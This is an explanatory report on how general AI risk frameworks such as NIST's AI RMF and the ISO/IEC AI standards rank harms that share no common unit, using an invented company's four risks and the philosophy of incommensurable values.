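# How general AI risk frameworks rank harms that share no common unit

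## Harms without a common unit, and the frameworks that rank them

A general AI risk framework, also called an omnibus framework in this report, is a standard, questionnaire or policy that sets out how an organisation should find, assess and treat every kind of harm its AI systems might cause. It differs from rules written for a single kind of harm, such as a data protection law. The harms it covers vary widely. A biased hiring tool denies people jobs, and a data leak exposes their private information. A model that helps somebody build a pathogen could lead to deaths. Fabricated news may damage an election without any identifiable victim. An organisation that adopts a general framework has to rank these harms, although no accepted unit measures them all.

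Organisations have to rank AI harms because they have limited staff, money and time before a launch. An engineer who spends March testing a model for biological misuse can't spend it auditing the hiring tool. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, partly so that decision-makers could divide finite resources among them. Trying to remove every risk can itself waste scarce resources, according to *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation that declines to rank its risks still ranks them in effect through its spending, without anyone having to defend the order.

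### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Most rankings start from two quantities. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period, and the period matters a good deal, since a 1% chance per year amounts to roughly a 63% chance per century. Expected harm combines the two:

expected harm = probability × size of the harm

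Saeri and colleagues interpret ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, as advising something close to ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion.

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company runs an AI assistant, and its risk team has listed four risks for the coming year.

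| Risk | Probability in the year | Size if it happens | Expected harm in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: biased screening of job applicants | 0.9 | 20,000 people wrongly refused | 18,000 people wrongly refused |
| B: leak of private records | 0.2 | 2 million people exposed | 400,000 people exposed |
| C: help with a biological attack | 1 in 10,000 | 2 million deaths | 200 deaths |
| D: loss of trust in election information | no agreed figure | no agreed count | no figure |

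The multiplication works for A, B and C, but it gives each answer in a different unit. Sorting by number alone puts B first, A second and C last, an order that depends on what the team chose to count. If the team counted leaked documents instead of people, at five documents per person, B's figure would rise to 2 million with nobody worse off. If it counted years of life lost, at 40 per victim, C's figure would rise from 200 to 8,000.

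(The 200 deaths also describe no year that could ever happen. In 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining year two million people do. Whether a company should treat that prospect like a steady loss of 200 lives a year is a separate dispute, and a common unit would not settle it.)

D fails at an earlier step, because even with a probability, the team would still have to agree on what to count. The number of voters who believe a false story is different from the number who no longer believe true ones. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk implies neither that the risk is high nor that it is low, but if the team leaves D's score blank, a spreadsheet will usually sort it to the bottom.

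### Incommensurable and incomparable

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recommends calling two values incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale gives distances in a common unit, as a yardstick does for length. Chang separates the weak claim that no single unit measures all values from the strong claim that no unit measures any two of them. The weak claim is enough to make AI risks hard to rank. Deaths from a biological attack and deaths from a faulty medical model share a unit, but a death and a leaked record don't, unless somebody stipulates one.

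Harms can be comparable even without a common unit. Two million deaths are worse than one wrongful refusal, and we can judge this without knowing how many refusals a death is worth. Such harms may still have a rank order or, according to a suggestion by Derek Parfit that Chang reports, a rough range by which one outweighs the other.

Two harms can also be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad. The terms are easily confused, because Joseph Raz, one of the philosophers most associated with the subject, used "incommensurable" for this condition, which is stronger than lacking a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's best-known case, a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement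 to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but it does not obviously do so.

Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The version in Chang (2017), *Hard Choices*, uses desserts:

1. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you.
2. You add whipped cream to the pie, which now tastes better than the plain pie did.
3. The pie with cream still does not taste better to you than the sorbet.
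4. Had the plain pie and the sorbet been equally good, anything better than the pie would also have been better than the sorbet. So they were not equally good.
5. The plain pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equal to it.

The same argument applies to harms. Suppose the company's team sets likelihood aside and judges, after long discussion, that neither A's 20,000 wrongful refusals nor D's damage to an election is worse. An engineer then finds a fix that spares 100 applicants, which makes A slightly less bad. If A and D had been equally bad, D would now be worse. Few people on the team would accept that sparing 100 applicants could settle a disagreement of that kind.

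One reply is that one harm really is worse, or the two really are equal, and nobody knows which. Chang has a good answer for desserts, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you, but nobody has that authority over jobs and elections. For harder cases, Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes an appointments committee that compares two philosophers' work, reads all of it, consults widely, and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive grounds for that judgment and isn't simply short of information. This answer has some force, but it fits the company's team badly, because the team hardly knows what D would consist of. Ignorance may still be the explanation for many pairs of AI harms.

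Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, where it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's main argument rests on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples. Some defend the vagueness view simply because it needs no new relation between values.

Chang concludes that a fourth relation exists beside better, worse and equal, and calls it being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo, for example, is more creative than the other. A line of imaginary sculptors could run down from Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, to one with no talent. Mozart is plainly comparable with that last sculptor. If one small change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the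 line, including Michelangelo. Chang admits that this argument looks like the old puzzle about how many hairs make a man bald, but argues at length that it is different. Because Chang counts parity as a kind of comparability, Chang's use of "incomparable" is narrower than the definition above and covers only pairs between which no positive relation holds.

A risk team does not need to settle the metaphysics, but the reason it cannot rank A and D affects what it should do next. If the problem is ignorance, more research on D may resolve it. If A and D are on a par or incomparable, no amount of research will, and the team has to choose on some other ground and state it. A numerical score hides this difference, because any method that gives each harm a number can only produce an order or a tie, and the smallest change to either number will break the tie.

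Comparisons also need what Chang calls a "covering consideration". One thing is better than another only with respect to beauty, well-being, or something else that matters in the choice. The company's lawyers might rank B highest because of the fines a leak would bring. Somebody counting lives would rank C highest, and somebody concerned with fair treatment might well choose A. They may agree about the facts, and even about the harms, but they have ranked with respect to different things. If a framework doesn't state its covering consideration, each reader may supply a different one.

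### Four ways to rank without a given unit

An organisation that must rank harms that share no unit can construct one, align ordinal scales, give some harms priority over others, or keep the harms separate and deliberate. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) makes some of the same distinctions for environmental decisions, separating a common cardinal measure, a common ordinal measure, and practical judgment that uses neither.

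One approach converts every harm to a single unit, usually money, and usually through cost-benefit analysis. If the company prices a wrongful refusal at $10,000 and one person's exposure in a leak at $100, A comes to $180 million a year and B to $40 million. C ranks first of the three if a death is priced above $900,000, and last if it is priced below $200,000. D cannot be ranked until someone prices it too. The rule is compensatory, meaning that a low score on one harm can offset a high score on another. Its merit is that anyone can see the prices and challenge them. The objection is that the prices don't measure any quantity that existed before they were set. Chang argues that if values are even weakly incommensurable, cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately describe what is gained and lost. Chang also notes that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated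 currency might do well enough for practical purposes. That is probably the best defence available to a risk team, though it justifies the prices only as a convention.

**Lining up ordinal scales.** An ordinal scale puts its levels in order without giving the distances between them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the classic example, the hardness of minerals. A framework can have separate scales for physical injury, privacy and damage to institutions, each running from 1 to 5, and treat a 4 on any of them as equally severe. Assessors can then give a harm a level without counting anything. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI harms by severity, uses the same idea. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, while disagreeing about how much worse.

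The numbers on such a scale are labels, however, and any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Stevens explains why this makes averaging them a problem. If three assessors rate one harm 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 2 and 5, the first has the higher mean, 3 against about 2.7. Renumbering the top level from 5 to 20 changes no judgment about any harm, but it raises the second harm's mean to about 7.7, above the first. The medians are 3 and 2 under both numberings. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, but the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

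An even larger assumption is that each level represents the same severity for every kind of harm. Each level is defined by a set of anchors, one example or number for each kind of harm, and these have to be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues, whose experts used a scale of this type, acknowledge that their anchors may not be. Their top level groups authoritarian lock-in with more than a million deaths, but they say lock-in may belong closer to a hundred million deaths.

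**Thresholds and lexical priority.** Under lexical priority, an organisation decides by one consideration first and uses the others only to break ties. Philosophers call the underlying idea trumping. Chang illustrates it by comparing the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. On a trumping view, no amount of chocolate outweighs the use of even a little finger. A milder view sets a threshold, perhaps at the loss of a big toe. More serious losses outweigh any amount of chocolate, while less serious ones can be traded for enough of it.

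A company might adopt the rule that any risk of more than 1,000 deaths in one event comes first. This puts C at the top without anyone having to put a price on a death. But C would stay at the top even if its probability were one in ten billion, unless the rule also set a minimum probability. And a team that applied lexical priority strictly would assign its last engineer to reducing the probability of C from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001 while the hiring tool went on rejecting people. Few people live by such a rule. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. This doesn't mean the doctor has misjudged the value of life. A threshold is easier to defend as a way to decide which risks get attention first, while leaving some resources for the others.

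Martinez-Alier and colleagues favour keeping harms separate and deliberating over them. Analysts draw up a table with one row for each criterion and one column for each option, then fill it with figures or descriptions without adding up the columns. Generally no option is best on every criterion, so decision-makers look for a compromise and give reasons for it. Their historical example is Otto Neurath, who in 1919 compared two factories with the same output, one using 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tons. Which plan is better depends on how much coal later generations will need and what other power they will have, and Neurath saw no way to reduce that to a single unit. Ludwig von Mises replied that economic calculation is impossible without prices.

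Mises assumes in his reply that a rational choice needs a common measure, which is the central point in dispute. The philosopher Martijn Boot (2017) notes that Raz regarded incommensurability as pervasive but still held that it does not prevent a rationally justified choice. Deliberation is less repeatable than calculation, however, because two committees with the same table may reach different rankings. An outsider can check their reasons and procedure, but there is no sum to verify.

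### The families of framework

Published AI frameworks use these methods alone or in combination. The NIST and ISO documents describe a process for managing risk and leave each organisation to decide which harms it will accept and how much of each. Shared severity scales rate injuries, financial losses and damage to institutions on the same set of levels. A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood, and a risk's position in the grid sets its priority. Point-scoring questionnaires, such as the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, turn answers about a system into a total score, which places the system in a tier with a fixed set of duties. Other assessments, such as the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, examine harms one by one without adding them together. The large AI developers' own frameworks mostly cover a few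 kinds of severe harm and tie safeguards to thresholds, so they would apply mainly to risk C of the invented company's four.

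## What the NIST and ISO documents require and leave open

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in January 2023. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published several standards on managing AI. Organisations that follow either the framework or the standards list harms and then rank them by priority, but neither source gives a rule for comparing one kind of harm with another.

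### NIST's framework, step by step

The NIST framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, the organisation sets up its policies, finds its risks, assesses them and acts on them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into numbered outcomes, such as MAP 5.1, and a companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve them. NIST doesn't fix the order of the functions, but it expects most users to set up governance first and then start mapping.

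NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude, or severity, of its consequences. It calls risk "a function of" the two but does not specify the function. The function could be multiplication or a lexical rule, which compares one factor first and uses the other only to break ties, and these can rank risks very differently. The consequences may fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the planet, and NIST gives no unit for any of them.

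Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST prescribes no level. If a regulator, profession or industry has already set one, the organisation should follow it, and otherwise it should define a "reasonable" tolerance for itself. NIST concedes that where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. This is probably true of the invented company's risk D, the loss of trust in election information.

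Under MAP 1.5, an organisation records its risk tolerances. The *Map* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests criteria covering financial, operational, safety and wellbeing, business, reputational and model risks. Most of these are risks of loss to the organisation itself. NIST also recommends that the decision whether to deploy a system stay independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, which is in tension with a tolerance that the organisation sets partly in financial and reputational terms.

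Under MAP 5.1, the organisation records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, good or bad. The evidence can come from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports or feedback from outsiders. NIST allows scales ranging from red-amber-green ratings to simulations and econometric models, and recommends that the organisation apply its scales uniformly to all its AI systems.

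Applying one scale uniformly prevents the team behind a hiring tool from grading itself more gently than the team behind a chatbot, but it doesn't make a grade mean the same thing for different harms. Suppose the invented company marks an impact red if it affects more than 10,000 people, amber if it affects more than 100, and green otherwise. A (20,000 people wrongly refused), B (2 million people exposed by a leak) and C (2 million deaths) are all red. The scale counts people and ignores what happens to them, so it treats a wrongful refusal the same as a death. The company has still documented the scale and applied it uniformly, and MAP 5.1 does not rule it out.

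Under NIST's MEASURE 1.1, measurement starts with "the most significant AI risks", so somebody must already have ranked them. NIST has separate outcomes for privacy, for fairness and bias, and for environmental impact, but none for weighing one of these against another. It recognises that the qualities of a trustworthy system can conflict, and it advises organisations to document the trade-offs so that managers have a traceable basis for their decisions. This record helps people reconstruct a decision later, but managers still have no rule for making one.

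Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation sets its priorities by impact, likelihood, and "available resources or methods". The last factor could decide many cases. The invented company knows how to retest a hiring tool but has no proven method for restoring trust in election information, so its team could rank A above D without judging A to be worse. This may be sensible, since effort should go where it can help, but anyone who saw only the finished list would read it as a ranking by severity.

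(MANAGE 1.4 contains a small puzzle. It has the organisation document its residual risks, which NIST defines there as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The invented company would have to add wrongful refusals to exposed people, deaths and lost trust. NIST probably means the whole collection. Elsewhere in the framework it defines residual risk as whatever remains after treatment, which needs no addition.)

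NIST comes closest to setting its own ranking when it advises which systems to assess first. A system may deserve higher initial priority if it was trained on large amounts of sensitive or personal data, or if its outputs affect people directly or indirectly. A system that interacts only with other computers and was trained on non-sensitive data may deserve lower priority. This advice ranks systems rather than harms, and only crudely. An AI agent that searches for flaws in other people's software might start near the bottom, although an attacker could do great damage with what it finds. NIST adds that lower-priority systems can still have downstream effects on safety and should be reassessed regularly.

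In July 2024 NIST supplemented the framework with a Generative AI Profile, for systems that produce text, images and other content. The Profile covers twelve risks, including false statements made with confidence, privacy loss, harmful bias, environmental impacts, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists the risks alphabetically. NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses, but ranks neither the actions nor the risks. It suggests factors for an organisation to consider when setting its own risk tiers, including harm to public safety and to fundamental rights, but does not weight them.

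### The instruction to stop

The framework limits this freedom in one passage. If a system presents unacceptable risks, NIST writes, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently. NIST's examples of unacceptable risks are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks.

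NIST sets no minimum probability for this rule, though a threshold rule needs one, so the invented company has to decide for itself whether a catastrophic risk is "present" in C. If any chance is enough, the company must stop, and so must every developer that cannot rule out such misuse. NIST also does not say how many deaths would count as "catastrophic". Even this exception to delegation depends on the organisation's own choice, because the examples illustrate "unacceptable" risk, which each organisation defines when it sets its tolerance.

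The passage also doesn't rank catastrophes above all other harms. A 90% chance of wrongly rejecting 20,000 people is arguably an imminent and significant impact. On a literal reading, the company should withdraw the hiring tool for bias as readily as it withdraws the assistant for biological misuse, but the passage gives it no basis for deciding which to repair first.

The passage does establish that a severe enough risk is a reason to stop developing a system, not merely to delay its release. While NIST was drafting the framework, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) as a resource for the agency and urged it to address such risks. They argued that assessments should cover factors that could lead to society-wide catastrophe, and that developers should look for unintended uses and misuses of their systems and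 report what they find. NIST's Playbook lists the paper among its references for MAP 5.1, so NIST knew the argument, but the listing does not show that the paper led to the instruction to stop.

In the Playbook's advice on tolerances, NIST also suggests that an organisation may consider not going ahead with a system if its risks are prohibitively difficult to map. For a harm like D, the missing score could then count against going ahead, which is the opposite of its effect in a spreadsheet. But this advice is optional, and both the Playbook and the framework it accompanies are voluntary.

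### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2023), is stricter in form. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation conforms to it, and its main clauses use "shall", whereas NIST mostly describes outcomes. However, those clauses mainly require the organisation to establish a process and keep records of it.

It begins with criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which the organisation writes. Clause 6.1.2 then has it carry out a risk assessment:

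1. Identify the risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives.
2. Assess the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies.
3. Assess the likelihood realistically, where this applies.
4. Determine a level for each risk and compare it with the criteria.
5. Prioritise the risks for treatment.

In the first step, a risk enters the assessment through its effect on the organisation's objectives, so if the invented company's objectives don't mention elections, D may never be assessed. In the second step, a lost contract and a lost life both count as consequences. The organisation decides how to get from such unlike consequences to a single level in step four.

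Clause 6.1.4 partly corrects the first step. It requires a separate assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, regardless of the organisation's objectives. The accompanying guidance lists many areas to examine. Those for individuals include fairness, safety and health, financial consequences and human rights, and those for societies include greenhouse gas emissions, access to jobs and misinformation for political gain. All four of the invented company's risks would probably appear in this assessment. But the organisation only has to "consider" the results in its risk assessment, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives no formula for doing so. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

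A company that finds no comparison rule in one document won't find it in the other, because both leave the comparison to the company. NIST has published a table that matches the outcomes of its framework to the clauses of the final draft of ISO 42001. It pairs MAP 1.5, on tolerances, with clause 6.1.1, under which the organisation writes its own criteria. It pairs MANAGE 1.2, on priorities, with several clauses including 6.1.2, under which the organisation prioritises by those criteria.

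ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), builds on ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. It keeps the ISO 31000 principle that a structured approach contributes to "consistent and comparable results", but the entry for AI-specific guidance on that principle reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The principle of including stakeholders, by contrast, gets most of a page. The standard advises organisations to talk with diverse internal and external groups, who can help define fairness criteria and identify what counts as bias. This is useful advice about whom to consult on one kind of harm, but it doesn't explain how to compare different kinds.

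ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or 42005, deals more directly with severity. One clause covers thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. The final draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use as one that laws, company policies or contracts constrain. The law firm CMS writes in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that the organisation should draw its thresholds from legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and set out how it escalates cases that cross them. It should also evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact and document how different objectives may interact.

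These four sources can easily disagree. Discrimination in hiring is illegal in many countries, so a legal threshold will catch it there. Few laws forbid lowering people's trust in election information, so that harm might pass a legal test and fail an ethical one. An organisation that consults all four sources still has to decide which one takes priority.

An organisation may also use triage, a quick sorting of systems before any full assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 gives the example of an organisation that fully assesses only "high-risk" systems, in which case it should document what makes a system high-risk. A shorter assessment can determine which systems qualify. Triage saves a lot of work, but it means the organisation does part of the ranking when it knows least about the systems. If the shorter assessment has a question about personal data but none about elections, the organisation may stop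 examining the system behind D before comparing D with any other harm.

### What "comparable results" can mean

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process in which repeated risk assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". On the most natural reading, an organisation that assesses the same system twice, or two of its own systems, should be able to compare the results. A company could then tell, for example, whether its hiring tool has become safer since last year.

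Two organisations' results may still not be comparable. For example, two companies might run the same assistant and face the same risks A and B, where the leak in B would include health records.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy harm is severe if | more than 5 million people are exposed | any health records are exposed |
| Employment harm is severe if | more than 1,000 people are wrongly refused | more than 100,000 people are wrongly refused |
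| A (20,000 people wrongly refused) | severe | not severe |
| B (2 million people exposed) | not severe | severe |

The first company works on A and the second on B. Each will get the same answer each time it repeats the assessment, and an auditor who checks each company against its own written criteria could pass both. A customer who saw "severe: 1" on both reports could not tell which company was safer, or even that they disagreed.

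Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. The first company rates both 1,001 wrongful refusals and 5,000,001 exposed people as "severe", but they count as equally bad only because the company set both thresholds. An auditor checking whether the ratings are valid might ask whether the two thresholds mark the same severity. Answering that requires an independent definition of severity, which 42001 does not contain. Consistency is much easier to achieve, since even an arbitrary ranking, such as alphabetical order, would be consistent.

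### The draft European standard

*AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) is a draft European standard that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to support the EU's AI Act, which puts AI systems into tiers with different duties. The draft went to national members for comment in May 2026.

The draft is narrower than the ISO standards and clearer about whose harm counts. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can affect one of those three. The draft expressly excludes managing risks to organisations themselves, so a fine or a damaged reputation is not ranked.

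Like NIST and ISO, the European drafters at CEN-CENELEC specify no acceptable levels of risk. Their draft requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", and it defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. But such evidence is not enough to set the criteria. Data can show that a hiring tool wrongly refused 20,000 people, and perhaps how many of them stayed out of work for a year, but not whether this is more or less acceptable than ten injuries.

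The draft does address total risk, with one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. It also has an annex on when interference with a fundamental right is acceptable. A provider will therefore have to reach a single verdict on a system that carries some risk to health and some risk to rights. The definition of a "serious incident", taken from the AI Act, requires no such overall judgment because it is a list. A death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment qualifies. The list is enough for deciding what a company must report, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix first.

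### Taking harms off the list

NIST is revising its framework, including which harms it mentions. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST reports this instruction in a notice at the top of its *Executive Summary* (2023). The 2023 text remains on NIST's website during the revision, and NIST plans to update the Playbook once the framework is finished.

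Deleting a harm from a list has the same effect on priorities as giving it a weight of zero. Under MAP 5.1, an organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, so an impact that nobody identifies gets no estimate, priority or budget. A weight of zero, however, would appear in the records, where somebody could object to it. If the invented company built its list of harms from a framework that never mentioned misinformation, D could already be missing from the list when the team met.

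The effect may be smaller than this suggests. The framework is voluntary, a company may add any harm it likes, and mention in the old text never guaranteed a harm high priority. The instruction is also open to interpretation. The core chapter refers to diversity, equity and inclusion most plainly in GOVERN 3, which concerns the mix of people who make decisions about risk. Removing it would change who ranks the harms. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, uses none of the listed words and could remain under a narrow reading of the instruction, as could MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. As NIST reports it, the instruction applies to the framework and does not mention the Generative AI Profile, whose twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and the integrity of information.

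The Action Plan presents the change as a protection of free speech. The 2023 list was itself a choice about what deserved attention, as a defender of the change could point out, because any finite list gives some harms an advantage. That is a reason to debate each entry openly, but removing a word does not explain why that harm matters less than those that remain.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, and lists election misinformation among the possible societal impacts. An international company that follows both this standard and the NIST framework may soon be assessing a harm for its ISO certificate that the revised NIST framework no longer mentions.

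### The arguments over delegation

The best argument for leaving the ranking to each organisation is that severity depends on context. A chatbot that invents a drug dose does little damage in a novelist's draft but could kill somebody in a clinic. NIST calls risk tolerances "highly contextual" and expects them to change as systems, policies and norms do. Many industries already have their own definitions of harm, and a single table of severities from NIST would conflict with them. NIST's authority to set such a ranking is also open to question, because it is a measurement and standards agency without the powers of a regulator, and deciding how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death is a moral and political matter. If some harms are incomparable or on a par, any exchange rate NIST published between them would also be falsely precise.

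But the organisation that sets the tolerance often doesn't bear the harm. NIST defines tolerance as readiness to bear a risk, but job applicants bear most of risk A, while the company gets most of the benefit from launching early. NIST and ISO both advise companies to consult the people affected, but neither gives those people a say in the final decision. ISO/IEC 42005 lists the organisation's risk appetite and competitive landscape among the factors that can shape an impact assessment process. These factors do influence companies, but they are poor reasons to rate a harm as less severe.

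A company that has to choose its own measure may also choose the one it already uses. NIST recommends that organisations fold AI risks into enterprise risk management, the system executives use to compare all the threats to a business. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on doing this for information technology, including AI. Under the draft, organisations would express risks from different fields in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them and divide resources. This brings unlike risks closer to a common measure, but that measure is loss to the enterprise. For the invented company, A becomes the cost of lawsuits and B the cost of fines, while D might cost nothing because it has no identifiable victim to sue.

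The need for context is a strong reason to let a hospital and a games company set different levels, but a much weaker reason not to ask how they compare harms. NIST or ISO could leave every level to the organisation and still require it to state the consideration it uses to rank harms, publish the examples that define each level for each kind of harm, and mark where cost or convenience decided the order. These requirements would not impose an exchange rate between harms. At present, the NIST framework calls for documentation but imposes no general duty to publish it, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide whether to share the results of its impact assessment with interested parties. The applicants in risk A may therefore be unable to find out where the company ranked the risk to them, or why.

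## Placing different harms on one severity scale

A company that follows NIST or ISO has to work out for itself how different kinds of harm compare. It can openly convert every harm into one unit, or adopt a ready-made scale that assigns deaths, financial losses and damaged elections to severity levels. Whoever writes those levels still decides, for example, how large a financial loss is as severe as a death, and some of these equivalences are very strange. The scale only looks like the more modest choice because nobody has to put an explicit price on a life.

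### Converting harms openly

US regulators price the risk of death with the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, that value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the value as prices and real incomes rise.

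At $14.2 million per death, the invented company's risk C, help with a biological attack, has an expected cost of $2.84 billion a year from 200 expected deaths. That is far more than the $180 million for biased hiring or the $40 million for the data leak, based on the prices the company chose earlier for those harms.

The $14.2 million figure describes how people treat small risks to themselves, and economists don't offer it as the price of a certain death. It leaves out most of other people's grief, as well as the effects of two million deaths at once on hospitals, food supplies and governments. It also depends on what people can afford, so richer countries usually put a higher price on the same risk.

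How to weigh age is also disputed. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It returned to a single value for all ages on 24 February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The Federal Register notice (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the Commission's approach when it was still a proposal. Because the multiplier was explicit, anyone who disagreed with it could object.

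Health researchers often use a different unit, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × the condition's weight)

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as two lost years. Measured in lost years, a death at 20 is a much greater loss than a death at 80, whereas a single value of a statistical life is the same for both.

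DALYs put deaths and illness on one scale, but they cover only health. At 40 lost years per victim, C comes to 8,000 DALYs a year. If each of the 18,000 applicants the hiring tool is expected to wrongly reject has six months of distress weighted 0.1, A comes to 900. Fair rejections that caused the same distress would give the same number, so it leaves out the discrimination itself. The leak in B and the lost trust in D count only if they make somebody ill.

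### A rubric with ten columns

A shared severity scale is meant to cover the harms that DALYs miss. The most detailed one for AI is a rubric that the MIT AI Risk Initiative assembled from earlier work. It has five severity levels for each of ten kinds of harm. The kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which sorted AI harms into types and left rating their severity to future versions of its framework.

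*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a scale with severity levels for each category of harm. Simon Mylius designed it to rate the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A language model first summarises each incident and lists its harms. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each listed harm without the original reports, because commentary in them had led to mistakes. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and the differences were more common where words rather than numbers defined the levels. The levels are for comparing harms within a category, such as two privacy harms or two injuries, and Mylius writes, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories".

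Saeri and colleagues then adapted the scale for a survey in which experts rated whole risks rather than single incidents. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels, considering all ten columns together. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the expert was to use the highest level, according to the instructions that the research group, MIT FutureTech, published with the results. That instruction makes sense only if a 4 in one column is worse than a 3 in another, which Mylius had declined to assume.

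Five of the ten columns look like this, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | No more than minor violations | Contained breach of basic data, at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
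| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
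| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent | Total surveillance, or privacy lost worldwide |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, and human and civil rights.

Three of the invented company's four risks are fairly easy to place. C, with two million deaths, is a 5. B exposes the records of two million people, so it is a 4. A is a 3, because a tool that wrongly refuses 20,000 applicants looks like widespread discrimination, and the rights column also gives a 3 for widespread violations that affect thousands of people. (If somebody counted the applicants' lost wages as a direct financial loss, an average of more than $5,000 each would take the total past $100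 million and A up to a 4.)

D could be rated anywhere from 2 to 5. An assessor who thinks of it as a misinformation campaign around one election will choose 2, and one who thinks it undermines democratic institutions will choose 3. The column for toxic content puts nationwide disinformation with social unrest at 4, and a global breakdown of truth and trust at 5. These readings differ mainly in how far the damage spreads, which nobody knows. Under the highest-level rule, an assessor who thinks all four are possible should pick the worst.

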